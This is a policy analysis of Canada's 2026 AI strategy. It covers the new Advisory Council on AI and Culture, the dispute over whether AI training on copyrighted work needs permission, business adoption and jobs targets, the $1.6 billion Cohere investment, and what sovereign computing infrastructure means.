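The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and Culture (the Culture Council) is the newest of Ottawa's AI advisory bodies. Marc Miller, Minister of Canadian Identity and Culture, and Evan Solomon, the AI minister, named its members and convened its first meeting on 19 November 2026. It advises both ministers on what AI means for film, music, publishing and other cultural work. Its hardest question, which AI for All does not answer, is whether AI companies need permission to train their systems on copyrighted work.

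### From Banff to the first meeting

The ministers promised the council at the end of the National Summit on Artificial Intelligence and Culture, held in Banff, Alberta, from 15 to 17 March 2026. The summit drew 314 people from arts organisations, technology companies, universities, unions, Indigenous organisations and governments, according to the Government of Canada's *What We Heard at The National Summit on Artificial Intelligence and Culture*. Participants discussed how to build AI tools for the cultural sector, protect creators' work and help cultural organisations use AI. In a video address, Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, who heads an international confederation of authors' societies, warned against broad exceptions that let developers use creative work without permission or payment.

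Participants blamed slow adoption mainly on unresolved legal and ethical issues rather than a lack of interest. One said, "You can't have a tool that's based on stolen work." AI for All makes a similar argument about trust for the whole economy, but the argument is more convincing for the cultural sector, because a publisher who believes that a company copied its books has a direct reason to avoid that company's product. Still, people who travel to a summit on AI and culture probably care more about copyright than most creators do, and participants noted that individual creators were already using AI more and more.

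The council's mandate shifted slightly between March and November. In the Government of Canada's *Leaders, creators and innovators come together at Canada’s first-ever national summit* (2026), the ministers wanted advice on both protecting cultural industries and helping them grow. Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026) later described the task as guiding the implementation of AI for All, with a focus on the sector's challenges and its opportunities to adopt AI. A strict reading could exclude copyright, which the strategy never mentions. But copyright is so clearly one of the sector's challenges that the ministers would find it awkward to rule it out.

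The House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage recommended a different arrangement in its April 2026 report, *Impacts of artificial intelligence on the creative industries*. It called for a working group on culture within the older Advisory Council on AI, and at least two more council members from the cultural community. The committee had held seven meetings in October and November 2025 and heard 43 witnesses, according to the report's catalogue entry. The ministers had already announced a separate body by the time the report came out. The government does not appear to have responded to the report.

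### The twelve members

Cole (2026), in *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture*, reported 14 members, but the official list has 12.

| Field | Member | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television | Samuel Bischoff | Directors Guild of Canada |
| Independent media production | Samantha Kaine | Independent Media Producers Association of Creative Talent |
| Music | Margaret McGuffin | Music Publishers Canada |
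| Book publishing | Stéphanie Hénault | Association nationale des éditeurs de livres |
| Games | Yves Jacquier | Ubisoft La Forge |
| Skills in the cultural sector | Pascale Landry | Compétence Culture |
| Indigenous data | Jonathan Dewar | First Nations Information Governance Centre |
| Minority-language media | Brenda O'Farrell | Consortium of Official Language Minority Community Media; Quebec Community Newspapers Association |
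| Research | Jeremy de Beer | University of Ottawa |
| Research | Amor Provins | Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) |
| Research | Afsoon Soudi | Creative AI Hub, Toronto Metropolitan University |
| AI company | Sean Power | Musical AI |

Six of the twelve (Bischoff, Hénault, Jacquier, Landry, McGuffin and Power) had spoken at Banff, so the ministers knew roughly what half the council would say. De Beer holds a research chair in innovation and intellectual property law. In the University of Ottawa's *Jeremy de Beer to help Canada navigate the complex impact of AI*, he says he wants to support creators and cultural industries but does not take a side on AI training.

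On copyright, the membership leans towards rights holders. Bischoff, Hénault, McGuffin and O'Farrell all come from organisations whose members create or publish protected work. Power's company tracks which recordings an AI system has drawn on so that their owners can be paid, so it would gain from a rule that made developers buy licences. No member comes from a company best known for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google or Cohere. Jacquier comes closest to having interests on both sides, because Ubisoft owns valuable games and also develops AI tools. The council might therefore agree fairly easily that training needs consent, but ministers would learn little from it about what such a rule would cost developers.

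The list also includes no actors' or musicians' union, although participants at Banff worried about companies cloning performers' voices and faces without consent. Canadian Heritage plans to rotate the membership as new questions arise, which could fill such gaps. It has not published a schedule or the length of members' terms, so ministers could also use rotation to drop members they find inconvenient.

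### Does training need permission?

The Copyright Act gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it. Developers make copies when they collect and process training data. According to the record on openparliament.ca, the copyright lawyer Barry Sookman told a parliamentary committee that this copying is infringement on its face, subject to the fair dealing exception.

HillNotes' *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing from the Library of Parliament, explains how that exception works. The copying must first serve a purpose named in the act: research, private study, education, parody, satire, criticism, review or news reporting. A court then considers six factors to decide whether the copying was fair: its purpose, character and amount, the alternatives to it, the nature of the work and the effect on the work.

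If a company copied 10,000 Canadian novels to train a chatbot, a judge could plausibly find the copying legal or illegal. The company could argue that training is research, and the Supreme Court of Canada held in 2004 that research can be commercial. Copying whole novels would probably count against the company, as would evidence that people bought fewer novels because of the chatbot. But the court also held in that case that the availability of a licence is not relevant to fairness, so it would not be enough for publishers to show that the company had refused to buy one.

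In 2025 two American judges found that training on copyrighted books was fair use, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. These rulings help only a little in Canada, because American fair use is open to any purpose, while a Canadian developer must fit training into one of the listed purposes. Canadian courts have also recently removed some of their own guidance. The Federal Court ruled in 2024 that Parks Canada had dealt fairly with a news site's paywalled articles, but the Federal Court of Appeal set aside its declarations in 2026. The law firm Smart & Biggar thinks it is unclear whether later judges will follow the Federal Court's reasoning, which matters for companies assessing the risk of training AI.

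### The argument over an exception

AI developers want Parliament to settle the question in their favour, usually through an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text or other data. In the government's last copyright consultation, Google argued that the law already allows training but should do so explicitly, and Cohere asked for the law to make clear that training does not infringe copyright, according to The Canadian Press' *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright* (2026). The law professor Michael Geist also supported an exception in his submission, calling it "long overdue" because other countries have one and it would encourage investment.

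Rights holders argue that the act needs no such change. Access Copyright, which licenses copying for authors and publishers, wrote in a submission to ISED's *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that training requires permission and that fair dealing does not cover it. The Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions (CDCE), which represents more than 50 organisations, and News Media Canada want the government to rule out a broad exception, as Australia has done. Marie-Julie Desrochers, who directs the CDCE, told The Canadian Press that a clear statement would help a licensing market develop. This is plausible, since few companies will pay for something that Parliament might soon make free.

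A compromise would be to allow training unless the owner objects. European Union law does this for text and data mining, and also requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. But HillNotes points out that owners who do not know a developer might use their work may never think to reserve their rights. The Museums Association's *Government drops plans to introduce copyright exception for AI training* (2026) reports that the British government had also preferred an opt-out but abandoned it in March 2026, after a consultation that drew 11,520 responses, many from rights holders.

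The heritage committee recommended the opposite default, under which developers could use a work only with the owner's prior consent. Bischoff had asked for an opt-in system when he appeared before a committee in the previous Parliament, according to openparliament.ca. Such a system would be expensive because a developer would have to find and pay the owners of millions of works, which Google could afford much more easily than a Canadian start-up. Collective licensing, in which one organisation grants permission for many owners, would reduce the problem, and many people at Banff favoured it.

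Views on parliamentary committees have changed considerably since 2019. That year, the Commons industry committee recommended a copyright exception for "informational analysis", and very few witnesses opposed it, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog (2024). The government did not act on it. The heritage committee's closer ties to the arts may explain part of the difference, but creators also had much more to lose from generative AI by 2026.

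### What the courts and ministers have decided

In the main Canadian case, a group of news publishers including The Canadian Press, Torstar, The Globe and Mail, Postmedia and CBC/Radio-Canada sued OpenAI in Ontario in late 2024. OpenAI replied that it does no business in the province and that the training and the collection of web content happened elsewhere (CP24, 2025). In November 2025 Justice Kimmel let the case go ahead but did not decide whether the Copyright Act applies to the conduct at issue (Sookman, 2025). OpenAI appealed and lost on 13 November 2026.

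A second case had the opposite result eleven days later. On 24 November, Justice Gagné of the Federal Court struck the statement of claim in a proposed class action that Kerry Clare and two other plaintiffs had brought against Meta, according to Sookman. This ruling also seems to have concerned jurisdiction. No Canadian court appears to have decided whether training an AI model is fair dealing.

Where a model is trained could matter more than any exception. If the act covers only copying done in Canada, a strict consent rule would apply to companies that train their models there but not to American companies that train theirs in the United States. The rule could disadvantage the Canadian companies the government wants to support while protecting few Canadian writers. A rule that applied to everyone who sells an AI product in Canada, such as a duty to disclose training data, would avoid much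 of this problem. According to the law firm Cassels, technology companies object that disclosure could reveal sensitive data and make Canada less competitive.

Ministers have not committed to any of this. In February 2026 Miller suggested that changes to the law "may" be needed, according to The Wire Report's *IP lawyer says current copyright framework enough to tackle AI issues* (2026). At Banff a month later he saw no need to amend the law. He called intellectual property reform a "multi-year process" but insisted that creators must be properly compensated, according to CFJC Today's *Culture minister says ‘serious conversation’ needed about AI systems and news media* (2026). Solomon had promised to address copyright in the AI strategy, but the word does not appear in it. The government's answer was to "stay tuned", according to Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright.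 Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’*.

The CDCE (2026) found Miller's position encouraging, because leaving the act alone means no new exception. But that does not guarantee payment, since the courts could still find that training is fair dealing. The duty of disclosure that the CDCE wants would probably need new legislation. Parliament is supposed to review the act every five years, which would be an obvious occasion for a fuller debate. The last report was in June 2019, and HillNotes puts the next review at June 2024, but Parliament has not reported on one since.

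In the meantime, the Culture Council could recommend measures that need no change to the act. Paul Deegan, chief executive of News Media Canada, wants the government to buy AI only from companies that pledge not to use content without permission. He supports national champions such as Cohere but thinks they should follow Canadian copyright law. A group of publishers that includes the Toronto Star is suing Cohere in the United States for allegedly copying their articles. The pledge would apply to foreign suppliers as well as Canadian ones. However, companies that believe training is already legal could sign it without changing their practices, unless the contract stated exactly what they had to license.

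### Credit, authorship and labels

Creators also want credit. Researchers at McGill University tested four AI systems on 2,267 Canadian news stories and found that the systems named no source about 82% of the time when answering from their training data, CFJC Today reported. Newer systems that search the web may cite sources more often, but a link doesn't help a newspaper much if readers get what they need without clicking.

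A related question is who owns work made with AI. Under Canadian law, an author must be human, and a work must involve skill and judgment that is more than mechanical. A novelist who uses AI to check spelling is clearly the author of the novel, but someone who publishes a book generated from a one-sentence prompt may have no copyright in it. Most cases will fall between these. The Directors Guild asked the heritage committee to keep human authorship as the rule, according to Playback's *Human authorship and copyright in the face of AI* (2025). The committee wanted the older Advisory Council to work out how much human involvement is enough, but the Culture Council, which includes an intellectual property scholar, now seems better suited.

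The committee also recommended two kinds of label, one for content that AI generated entirely and another for work that people made with its help. The first kind is easier to justify. If a film needed the second kind because an editor had used AI to remove background noise, nearly every film might soon carry one, and audiences would learn to ignore it. Library and Archives Canada, a federal body, has already had to decide which books count as AI-made. It changed its policy to limit the standard book numbers it gives such books, according to Global News' *Library and Archives Canada cracking down on AI books amid copyright threats*.

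### French and Indigenous languages

AI for All promises support for tools that protect and promote French and Indigenous languages. The copyright problem is harder for French-language culture. A model needs a lot of Québec writing to handle Québec French well, but much of the best writing is under copyright. If publishers refused to license it, people in Québec might end up using models trained mostly on English or European French. If developers took it without paying, the publishers would have less money for new books. Hénault's association has good reasons to avoid both outcomes, and a trial of a collective licence for French-language works might be useful.

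The strategy offers little help with the data itself. *Canada's National AI Strategy*, by Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer, reports that the government calls data a strategic national asset but limits its plans to health data for now. The government has separately brought in Mila to guide a strategy for cultural data.

Copyright fits Indigenous languages poorly. The copyright in an old recording of an elder may belong to the museum or university that made the recording, and it eventually expires, but a community may see the story as its own forever. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises a right to control such heritage, and HillNotes suggests that a future review of the Copyright Act could examine whether the act respects that right. At Banff, one participant described an AI system that runs only on data her community controls, which lets the community set its own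 limits. Dewar's organisation promotes First Nations' ownership and control of their data, so he is well placed to raise the issue. The list includes no Inuit or Métis organisation.

### The $50 million Creative Technology Program

The strategy's main spending on culture is a new $50 million Creative Technology Program, which is meant to help creators use AI "on their own terms". This is about 2% of the $2.3 billion in new and expanded funding announced with the strategy. It could fund 1,000 grants of $50,000. When the strategy came out, Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer found no timeline for its cultural measures and no commitment about which department would spend the money.

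A grant can pay for training or software, but it cannot remove the legal doubts that participants at Banff described as the main obstacle. The Culture Council could suggest a way for the money to help with both, such as favouring AI tools whose makers had licensed their training data, which would give developers a small reason to buy licences. But few of the best tools might qualify, at least at first, so creators would get help to use AI on the government's terms rather than their own. A sensible compromise would be to require applicants to say which tools they plan to use, and to offer larger grants for tools trained on licensed data.

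### How the council compares with the National Council

| | Culture Council | National Council |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Miller and Solomon | The prime minister |
| Subject | AI and culture | AI for All as a whole |
| Members | 12, announced with their organisations | 13, announced by name only |
| Rotation | Planned, but with no published schedule | Not public |
| First meeting | 19 November 2026 | None announced |
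| Formal link to the other council | None published | None published |

The Culture Council comes closer to the sector-based representation that AI by All proposes for the National Council. But Canadian Heritage chose the members for their expertise and experience and does not describe them as delegates. It is therefore unclear whether McGuffin would have to consult Music Publishers Canada before agreeing to a recommendation, or whether she would keep her seat if she changed jobs.

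The National Council has the more powerful sponsor. No one sits on both councils, so they could give conflicting advice on copyright. Suppose Carney asked the National Council how to help Canadian companies build large AI models. Jordan Jacobs, whose firm has invested in Cohere, might reasonably suggest a copyright exception for AI training, and no one from publishing or music would be there to object. The Culture Council might then advise Miller and Solomon to rule out any exception. Solomon receives the Culture Council's advice and leads the strategy on which the National Council advises, but he could spot the conflict only if someone showed him both recommendations. The Privy Council Office team could prevent this by sending the Culture Council any question that affects copyright before the National Council answers it.

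## Business adoption, jobs and national champions

Most of the numerical targets in AI for All concern the economy. ISED sets four main ones:

- The share of businesses using AI should rise from 12% to 60% by 2034.
- AI adoption should help create up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031.
- Young people should get up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements by 2031.
- GDP should gain 3%, which ISED puts at nearly $200 billion. This target has no date.

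### From 12% to 60%

Going from 12% adoption in 2025 to 60% in 2034 requires an average gain of about 5.3 percentage points a year. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as willing buyers run out. On such a curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a fairly steady factor each year, so it is a better measure of progress. That ratio has to rise elevenfold for adoption to reach 60%.

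ISED's starting point was out of date within a week. On 11 June 2026, Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) put the share of businesses that had used AI to produce goods or services in the past year at 19.2%.

| Year | Businesses using AI | Users per 100 non-users |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.1% | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 12.2% | 13.9 |
| 2026 | 19.2% | 23.8 |
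| 2034 (target) | 60% | 150 |

To reach 60% on schedule, business adoption of AI in Canada has to rise from 19.2% by about 5.1 percentage points a year. It rose by 7 points in the past year, and at that pace it would pass 60% in 2032. The ratio of businesses that use AI to those that don't has to grow by about 26% a year, and it grew by 71% in the past year.

Some countries have moved faster. In Denmark, the share of firms using AI rose from about 15% in 2023 to 42% in 2025, or roughly 13 points a year, according to Eurostat. But Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees. The Canadian survey includes them, and they make up about three-quarters of Canadian businesses.

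The target is therefore less far-fetched than it looked in June, but the last part of the increase will be difficult. Two in five businesses told Statistics Canada that AI was not relevant to them. If none of them adopted it, every other business would have to use AI for Canada to reach 60%. Even in the leading sector, information and cultural industries, only 42.3% of businesses use AI, compared with 9.2% in construction and 4.5% in agriculture. Some businesses that see no use for AI today will probably change their minds as the tools improve. For example, a roofer may use it to prepare estimates in 2030.

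Firms' plans are little help in forecasting AI adoption, partly because analysts interpret them differently. ISED treats 14.5% as the total share of businesses that planned to use AI by mid-2026. Li and Liu, in *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms*, add it to the 12.2% already using AI, which would make 26.7%. The actual figure was above 14.5% but well below 26.7%.

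The measure also doesn't show how much firms use AI. A company that answers a few customers with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its production around AI. More than half of the businesses using AI had not changed training or staffing because of it. Canada could therefore reach 60% without gaining much productivity. Statistics Canada will start publishing new AI statistics in 2027. If these use a different definition, adoption could appear to rise or fall suddenly, so the government should decide now which series the target refers to.

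### Is the GDP gain $100 billion or $200 billion?

Canada's annual GDP is roughly $3.3 trillion, so 3% of it is about $100 billion, and $200 billion is about 6%.

The $200 billion is most likely a total for several years. *AI on the Horizon* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Signal49, describes it as a boost over the next five years. But if the gain grew evenly to 3% over that time, the extra output would add up to about $300 billion. A total of $200 billion implies a slower start, with most of the gain arriving late. Alternatively, ISED may have mixed two estimates, because elsewhere it cites a forecast that generative AI alone could add $187 billion a year by 2030. ISED gives no method, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

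It is also unclear how much of the gain would come from the strategy. ISED expects AI to raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year before the strategy has any effect, which compounds to between 1.5% and 5.6% over five years. A 3% gain is within this range, so Canada could achieve it even if AI for All had no effect.

The United States shows little sign of such gains so far. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption was growing rapidly but its effect on national productivity growth still appeared small. The effect could still be large by 2031, since firms often take years to reorganise around a new technology.

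The Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC), a state-owned bank that lends to smaller companies, offers more optimistic evidence. Signal49 cites its finding that small and medium-sized businesses using AI report being 24% more productive than the rest. But well-run firms are probably quicker to buy AI, so AI may explain only part of the difference. BDC also lends for AI projects, which gives it a reason to present them favourably.

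### Jobs created and jobs lost

ISED describes the jobs target inconsistently. In its list of outcomes, it says AI adoption will help create "up to" 250,000 jobs, but later in the same document it projects "over" 250,000 "AI-relevant" jobs. ISED does not define an AI-relevant job or show how it reached the figure.

The target of 250,000 new jobs is within reason, at about 1.2% of Canada's roughly 21 million jobs. If adoption stayed on course for 60%, about 330,000 more firms would be using AI by 2031, so the target amounts to three new jobs for every four of those firms. It looks much more ambitious if "AI-relevant" means jobs that ISED already counts as directly associated with AI. There are 150,000 of those now, and the total would have to grow by about 22% a year to reach 400,000 by 2031.

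ISED gives no estimate of jobs lost, so the target appears to count only jobs created. If AI eliminated 250,000 other jobs over the same period, the government could meet its target with no change in total employment.

The GDP target makes this omission more serious, because ISED expects the gain to come from labour productivity. If each worker produces 3% more, the country can make the same goods and services with about 600,000 fewer workers. Employers may not cut that many jobs, since cheaper products usually sell better and people spend the savings on other things. But how many jobs remain depends on how much demand grows, which ISED does not discuss.

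The evidence on job losses is fairly reassuring so far. Nearly 90% of Canadian businesses using AI reported no change in their employment levels, according to BetaKit's *StatsCan finds AI adoption has doubled in businesses*. In the United States, Carollo and colleagues found small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market. But the Canadian survey dates from spring 2025, before large employers such as Shopify and OpenText adopted AI-first policies. It also covered only each firm's own staff, so if a company used AI to win customers from a rival, its answer would not include jobs lost at the rival.

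The 90,000 opportunities for young people are easier to trace. ISED expects 45,000 from the Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs, 35,000 from other initiatives such as Skills for Success, and 10,000 from programmes run by Mitacs, which arranges research internships. Many of these are temporary, and an eight-week summer job seems to count as much as a permanent post. The main programmes existed before the strategy, so some of the placements might have happened anyway. It is unclear whether the 90,000 are part of the 250,000. Signal49 and the law firm Blakes count them as part of it, but ISED lists them separately.

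### Loans and regional funding

The government's main tool for adoption is LIFT, a $500 million BDC programme that began in April 2026. BDC advises a company on how it could use AI, then lends it up to $2 million for a software project or up to $5 million for physical automation, such as robots. The company is supposed to repay the loan from the money it saves or earns. Only companies with at least $1 million in annual sales normally qualify, according to Signal49. A much smaller company could hardly repay a $2 million loan, but the threshold excludes many of the firms that do not use AI.

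LIFT is also small compared with the target. Canada has about 1.3 million small and medium-sized businesses with employees, and roughly 530,000 more of them would have to adopt AI to reach 60%. BDC hopes LIFT will reach more than 1,000 companies, or about one in 500 of those needed. Only 10.6% of businesses named cost as a barrier to using AI, so most of the others may not want a loan.

The other large programme is the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which gets another $500 million. It works through the federal regional development agencies, which fund companies that want to use or sell AI. On the Prairies, the expanded initiative covers adoption in five sectors and helps Canadian AI companies find customers (Kervin, 2026, *Ottawa expands AI support across the Prairies*). This could work better than a loan for firms that cannot see what AI would do for them, because an agency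 can introduce a grain company to a supplier that already serves similar firms. But if the average project cost $100,000, $500 million would pay for 5,000 projects, or about 1% of the firms needed.

Tax breaks can reach more businesses because any eligible firm can claim them. ISED is counting on a research tax credit and the Productivity Super-Deduction of 2025, which lets companies write off investments faster. The Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026) adds a "Productivity Mega Deduction". But such measures also reward companies for investments they would have made anyway.

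Most new adoption will therefore have to happen without a federal loan or grant, probably as AI gets cheaper and comes built into software that firms already use. The programmes could still help some companies use AI well, but reaching 60% adoption by 2034 would by itself be weak evidence that the programmes worked.

### The health mission

The government hopes to create uses for AI through its missions programme rather than wait for individual firms to find them. ISED hopes the $200 million health mission will shorten emergency waits, improve access to family doctors and reduce physicians' paperwork. Another $200 million will go to linking health data, which developers need to build and test medical AI.

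ISED gives a good example of a technology that a mission could spread. CHARTWatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, monitors patients' vital signs and warns staff hours before someone is likely to get dangerously ill. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital turned it on, according to a study in the Canadian Medical Association Journal. A mission could pay to install the system in 50 more hospitals and check whether deaths fell there too, which would give the programme the measurable target it still lacks.

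The provinces run most hospitals, so Ottawa cannot carry out the mission alone. Canada spends roughly $400 billion a year on health care, about 2,000 times the mission's budget. That budget can pay for trials and for the first hospitals, but the provinces would have to cover the running costs. Without their early agreement, the mission could easily produce successful pilot projects that never spread to other hospitals.

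### The growth fund and the 2026 budget

The $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund is for AI companies that have outgrown start-up funding and might otherwise look for money abroad. It will sometimes take equity, making the government a part-owner. According to The Logic, this is a change for Ottawa, which has usually given companies grants or loan-like financing. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* (2026) reported that officials promised more details of the fund in the months after the strategy's launch.

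If the fund put $50 million into a company worth $450 million before the deal, it would own 10%. If the company later sold for $2 billion and had issued no new shares since, taxpayers would get $200 million, compared with $50 million plus interest from a loan. If the company failed, the shares would probably be worthless. Private funds accept such losses because a few big successes cover them. At $50 million each, this fund could back only ten companies, so it might not have a big success.

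The budget of 5 November 2026 did more for private investors. As McIntyre (2026), in *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget*, reported, its Canada Growth Incentive has two main parts:

- Entrepreneurs who sell a business will pay no tax on up to $15 million of their gains.
- People who sell shares in one Canadian company and reinvest in another will have up to five years to do so in some circumstances. At present they must reinvest by the end of the next calendar year to defer the tax.

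An investor with a $1 million gain would normally owe roughly $250,000 at the top tax rate, so the longer deadline leaves more people with that money to invest. The change largely fulfils the strategy's promise to explore ways of encouraging reinvestment, and it resembles what Daniel Debow recommended on the AI Strategy Task Force. But it covers Canadian small businesses, not just AI companies. The government expects the two tax breaks to cost $715 million over five years, more than the whole growth fund.

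The tax exemption for entrepreneurs could work against the policy on national champions, because it rewards founders for selling their companies and nothing reported so far limits it to sales to Canadian buyers. Its supporters would reply that it gives people a reason to found companies in Canada, since the United States already offers a similar tax break.

The budget also includes $1 billion for AI in federal departments and a plan to merge BDC with Export Development Canada, which finances exporters. A single lender might help companies that want to adopt AI and sell abroad, but the reorganisation could distract BDC just as LIFT begins.

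### Cohere

Cohere is the clearest case of a national champion. The company, founded in Toronto in 2019, sells its language models only to businesses and governments. Its main selling point is that a bank or a defence ministry can use its models in a highly secure setting without giving up sensitive data. Customers include the Royal Bank of Canada, Fujitsu and the German submarine maker TKMS. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports that Cohere now has 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier. This implies that it had only about 15 customers in 2025, unless it has changed how it counts them.

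On 29 October 2026, Carney announced that the government would invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere. This is more than three times the growth fund and about 70% of the $2.3 billion announced with AI for All. It adds to the $240 million Ottawa had already promised towards Cohere's computing. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the government will pay in stages and Cohere will report regularly on its commitments. By 2030 it must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least $1.7 billion to additional computing there. It must also remain incorporated and headquartered in Canada, support research partnerships, and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

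Cohere's computing commitment is only $100 million more than the government's maximum investment, so the company could meet most of it with public money. The investment works out to $1.6 million per job. That would be very expensive as a subsidy, but the government gets shares in return and could make a profit.

Taxpayers will own a small part of Cohere. Trinh puts the company's value at $36 billion, so the full $1.6 billion would buy about 4.4%. Cohere has more than 60 investors, including the American chipmaker Nvidia, Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group. The government's money is part of a financing round that could reach $7 billion, according to *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere* (Potter, 2026).

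Cohere is also becoming less purely Canadian. On 16 September it agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, in a deal reportedly worth US$20 billion that still needed regulatory approval. The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). A second headquarters does not obviously break the promise to keep one in Canada. The merger could also give Cohere easier access to European governments that want an alternative to American suppliers, and a champion that sold only to Canadians would struggle to pay for advanced models. But the government's listed commitments do not include Canadian majority ownership or a veto over a sale, so the company could keep its Toronto office while foreign shareholders made the main decisions.

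Carney announced the investment 27 days after he launched the National Council and asked it for advice on national champions. The talks had probably begun well before then, and it is not publicly known whether he consulted the council. Jordan Jacobs should have stayed out of any council discussion of the investment, because his firm is an investor in Cohere. If Carney did not consult the council, it had no say in the largest decision so far on a subject it was asked to advise on.

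### Whether to back chosen companies

The argument for national champions is partly that Canada pays to train researchers but other countries get many of the companies. Nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up with headquarters outside the country, according to ISED. A large domestic company also benefits people who don't own its shares, because its engineers leave to found other firms and its suppliers learn to serve a demanding customer. Private investors don't profit from these benefits, so they may invest less than would be best for the country.

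Security is another reason to support a domestic supplier. If a foreign government ordered its AI companies to stop serving Canada, a Canadian supplier would be valuable even if its models were somewhat worse. This argument is stronger for Cohere than for most Canadian AI companies, because few others could replace a foreign company's language model. It justifies keeping such a supplier in business, but not necessarily owning shares in it. The government could also support it with contracts or by helping to pay for computing, as it does for smaller companies that buy from Canadian-controlled providers.

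The usual objection to backing national champions is that governments are bad at choosing companies. Element AI, a Montréal company that Yoshua Bengio co-founded, was once Canada's best-known AI start-up. It raised US$257 million from investors that included Québec's public pension fund, then sold itself to the American company ServiceNow in 2020 for a reported US$230 million. The case shows that public money cannot keep a company Canadian if its business fails, but not that officials choose worse than private investors, who also misjudged Element AI.

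Arvind Gupta, a computer scientist who sat on the AI Strategy Task Force, told The Logic that the growth fund could work if Ottawa invested alongside experienced venture capital firms instead of choosing companies itself. He pointed to Israel, where this approach has worked well. Private investors then risk their own money on the same terms, which makes an inflated price less likely. The Cohere deal partly follows this advice, since Nvidia, Bell and Schwarz also invested. But Nvidia may earn back some of its investment by selling Cohere chips, so its participation is weaker evidence that the price was fair.

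Backing one company can also hurt others. A smaller Canadian firm that builds language models must now compete with one that the government partly owns, praises in its national strategy and may favour when buying AI. CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* quotes Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, on how often Canada loses entrepreneurs to the United States. That loss is a problem, but $1.6 billion could instead have paid for 32 investments of $50 million in younger companies. Most of those companies would probably have stayed small, and none could have replaced Cohere soon. The choice depends on whether the government mainly wants a secure supplier of AI models or a larger number of Canadian AI companies.

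Ownership also gives the government a conflict of interest. It regulates AI, buys it and now profits when one supplier does well. A strict privacy rule or a lost contract could reduce the value of its shares. The staged payments are a sensible safeguard, but they have the same weakness. If Cohere missed its jobs target, the government could refuse to pay the next instalment, though this would probably lower the value of the shares it had already bought.

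## Computing infrastructure under Canadian control

A Canadian model developer such as Cohere supplies only one layer of an AI service. The service also needs a data centre, a company to run it, cloud software and chips, and any of these may be under foreign control. People often use "sovereign" for all the layers together, which hides large differences in who controls each one. A Canadian-owned data centre, for example, may run American software on American-designed chips.

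The table shows which layers would come under Canadian control if a Canadian company ran a data centre in Canada.

| Layer | What Canadian control would mean | Would a Canadian operator provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The computers and data are in Canada | Yes, but an American operator could too |
| Ownership | Canadians own the operator and make its main decisions | Yes |
| Law | Only Canadian authorities can give the operator orders | Mostly, unless it also does business abroad |
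| Cloud software | Canadians can maintain it without a foreign supplier | Only if the software is Canadian or open-source |
| Chips | Canada can make or replace them | No |
| Models | Canadians can run and change them independently | Only if the model is Canadian or free to download |

### How a foreign order reaches data in Canada

A hospital in Montréal might keep patient records with an American cloud company, in a data centre a few kilometres away. An American prosecutor investigating billing fraud could get a warrant for some of those records from an American court and serve it on the company's head office. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, a provider under American jurisdiction must hand over data that it controls, even if the data is in another country. An engineer at the head office may be able to copy the records over the network, without anyone entering the data centre. The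 company can challenge the warrant, but a court may forbid it to tell the hospital.

Canadian privacy law still applies to the hospital, but it does not cancel the American warrant. Encryption helps if only the hospital holds the key, because the company can then hand over only scrambled files. But an AI system normally has to unscramble records to analyse them, so encryption protects them least when the hospital uses AI.

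If a Canadian company with no American business ran the data centre, the prosecutor would normally have to ask the Canadian government for help, and a Canadian court would rule on the request. A Canadian company with American offices or customers would offer less protection, because an American court might claim jurisdiction over it too.

Warrants for hospital records are probably rare, and a foreign government could do more harm by cutting off a service. In AI for All, ISED wants infrastructure that does not depend on platforms a foreign government can restrict or withdraw. Using a Canadian operator would remove the most direct danger, an order from Washington to stop serving the hospital, but the operator would still depend on foreign suppliers. If the United States banned chip exports to Canada, the installed chips would keep working, but the operator would struggle to replace them or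 add more. Software that needs a foreign company's licence or security updates could fail sooner.

### Ottawa's definitions

AI for All defines sovereign infrastructure only in general terms, but two federal programmes are more exact.

The first is the AI Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller companies pay for computing. Since late November 2026 it has covered up to 80% of the cost if the company buys from a "sovereign" provider. According to McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, such a provider must be incorporated in Canada, have Canadian owners, and make its decisions and store and process data there. The fund covers only 50% if the provider is a Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company. In its first phase, it covered 67% for both kinds of provider, as long as the computers and data stayed in Canada. The government has therefore moved from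 a test of location to a test of ownership and control.

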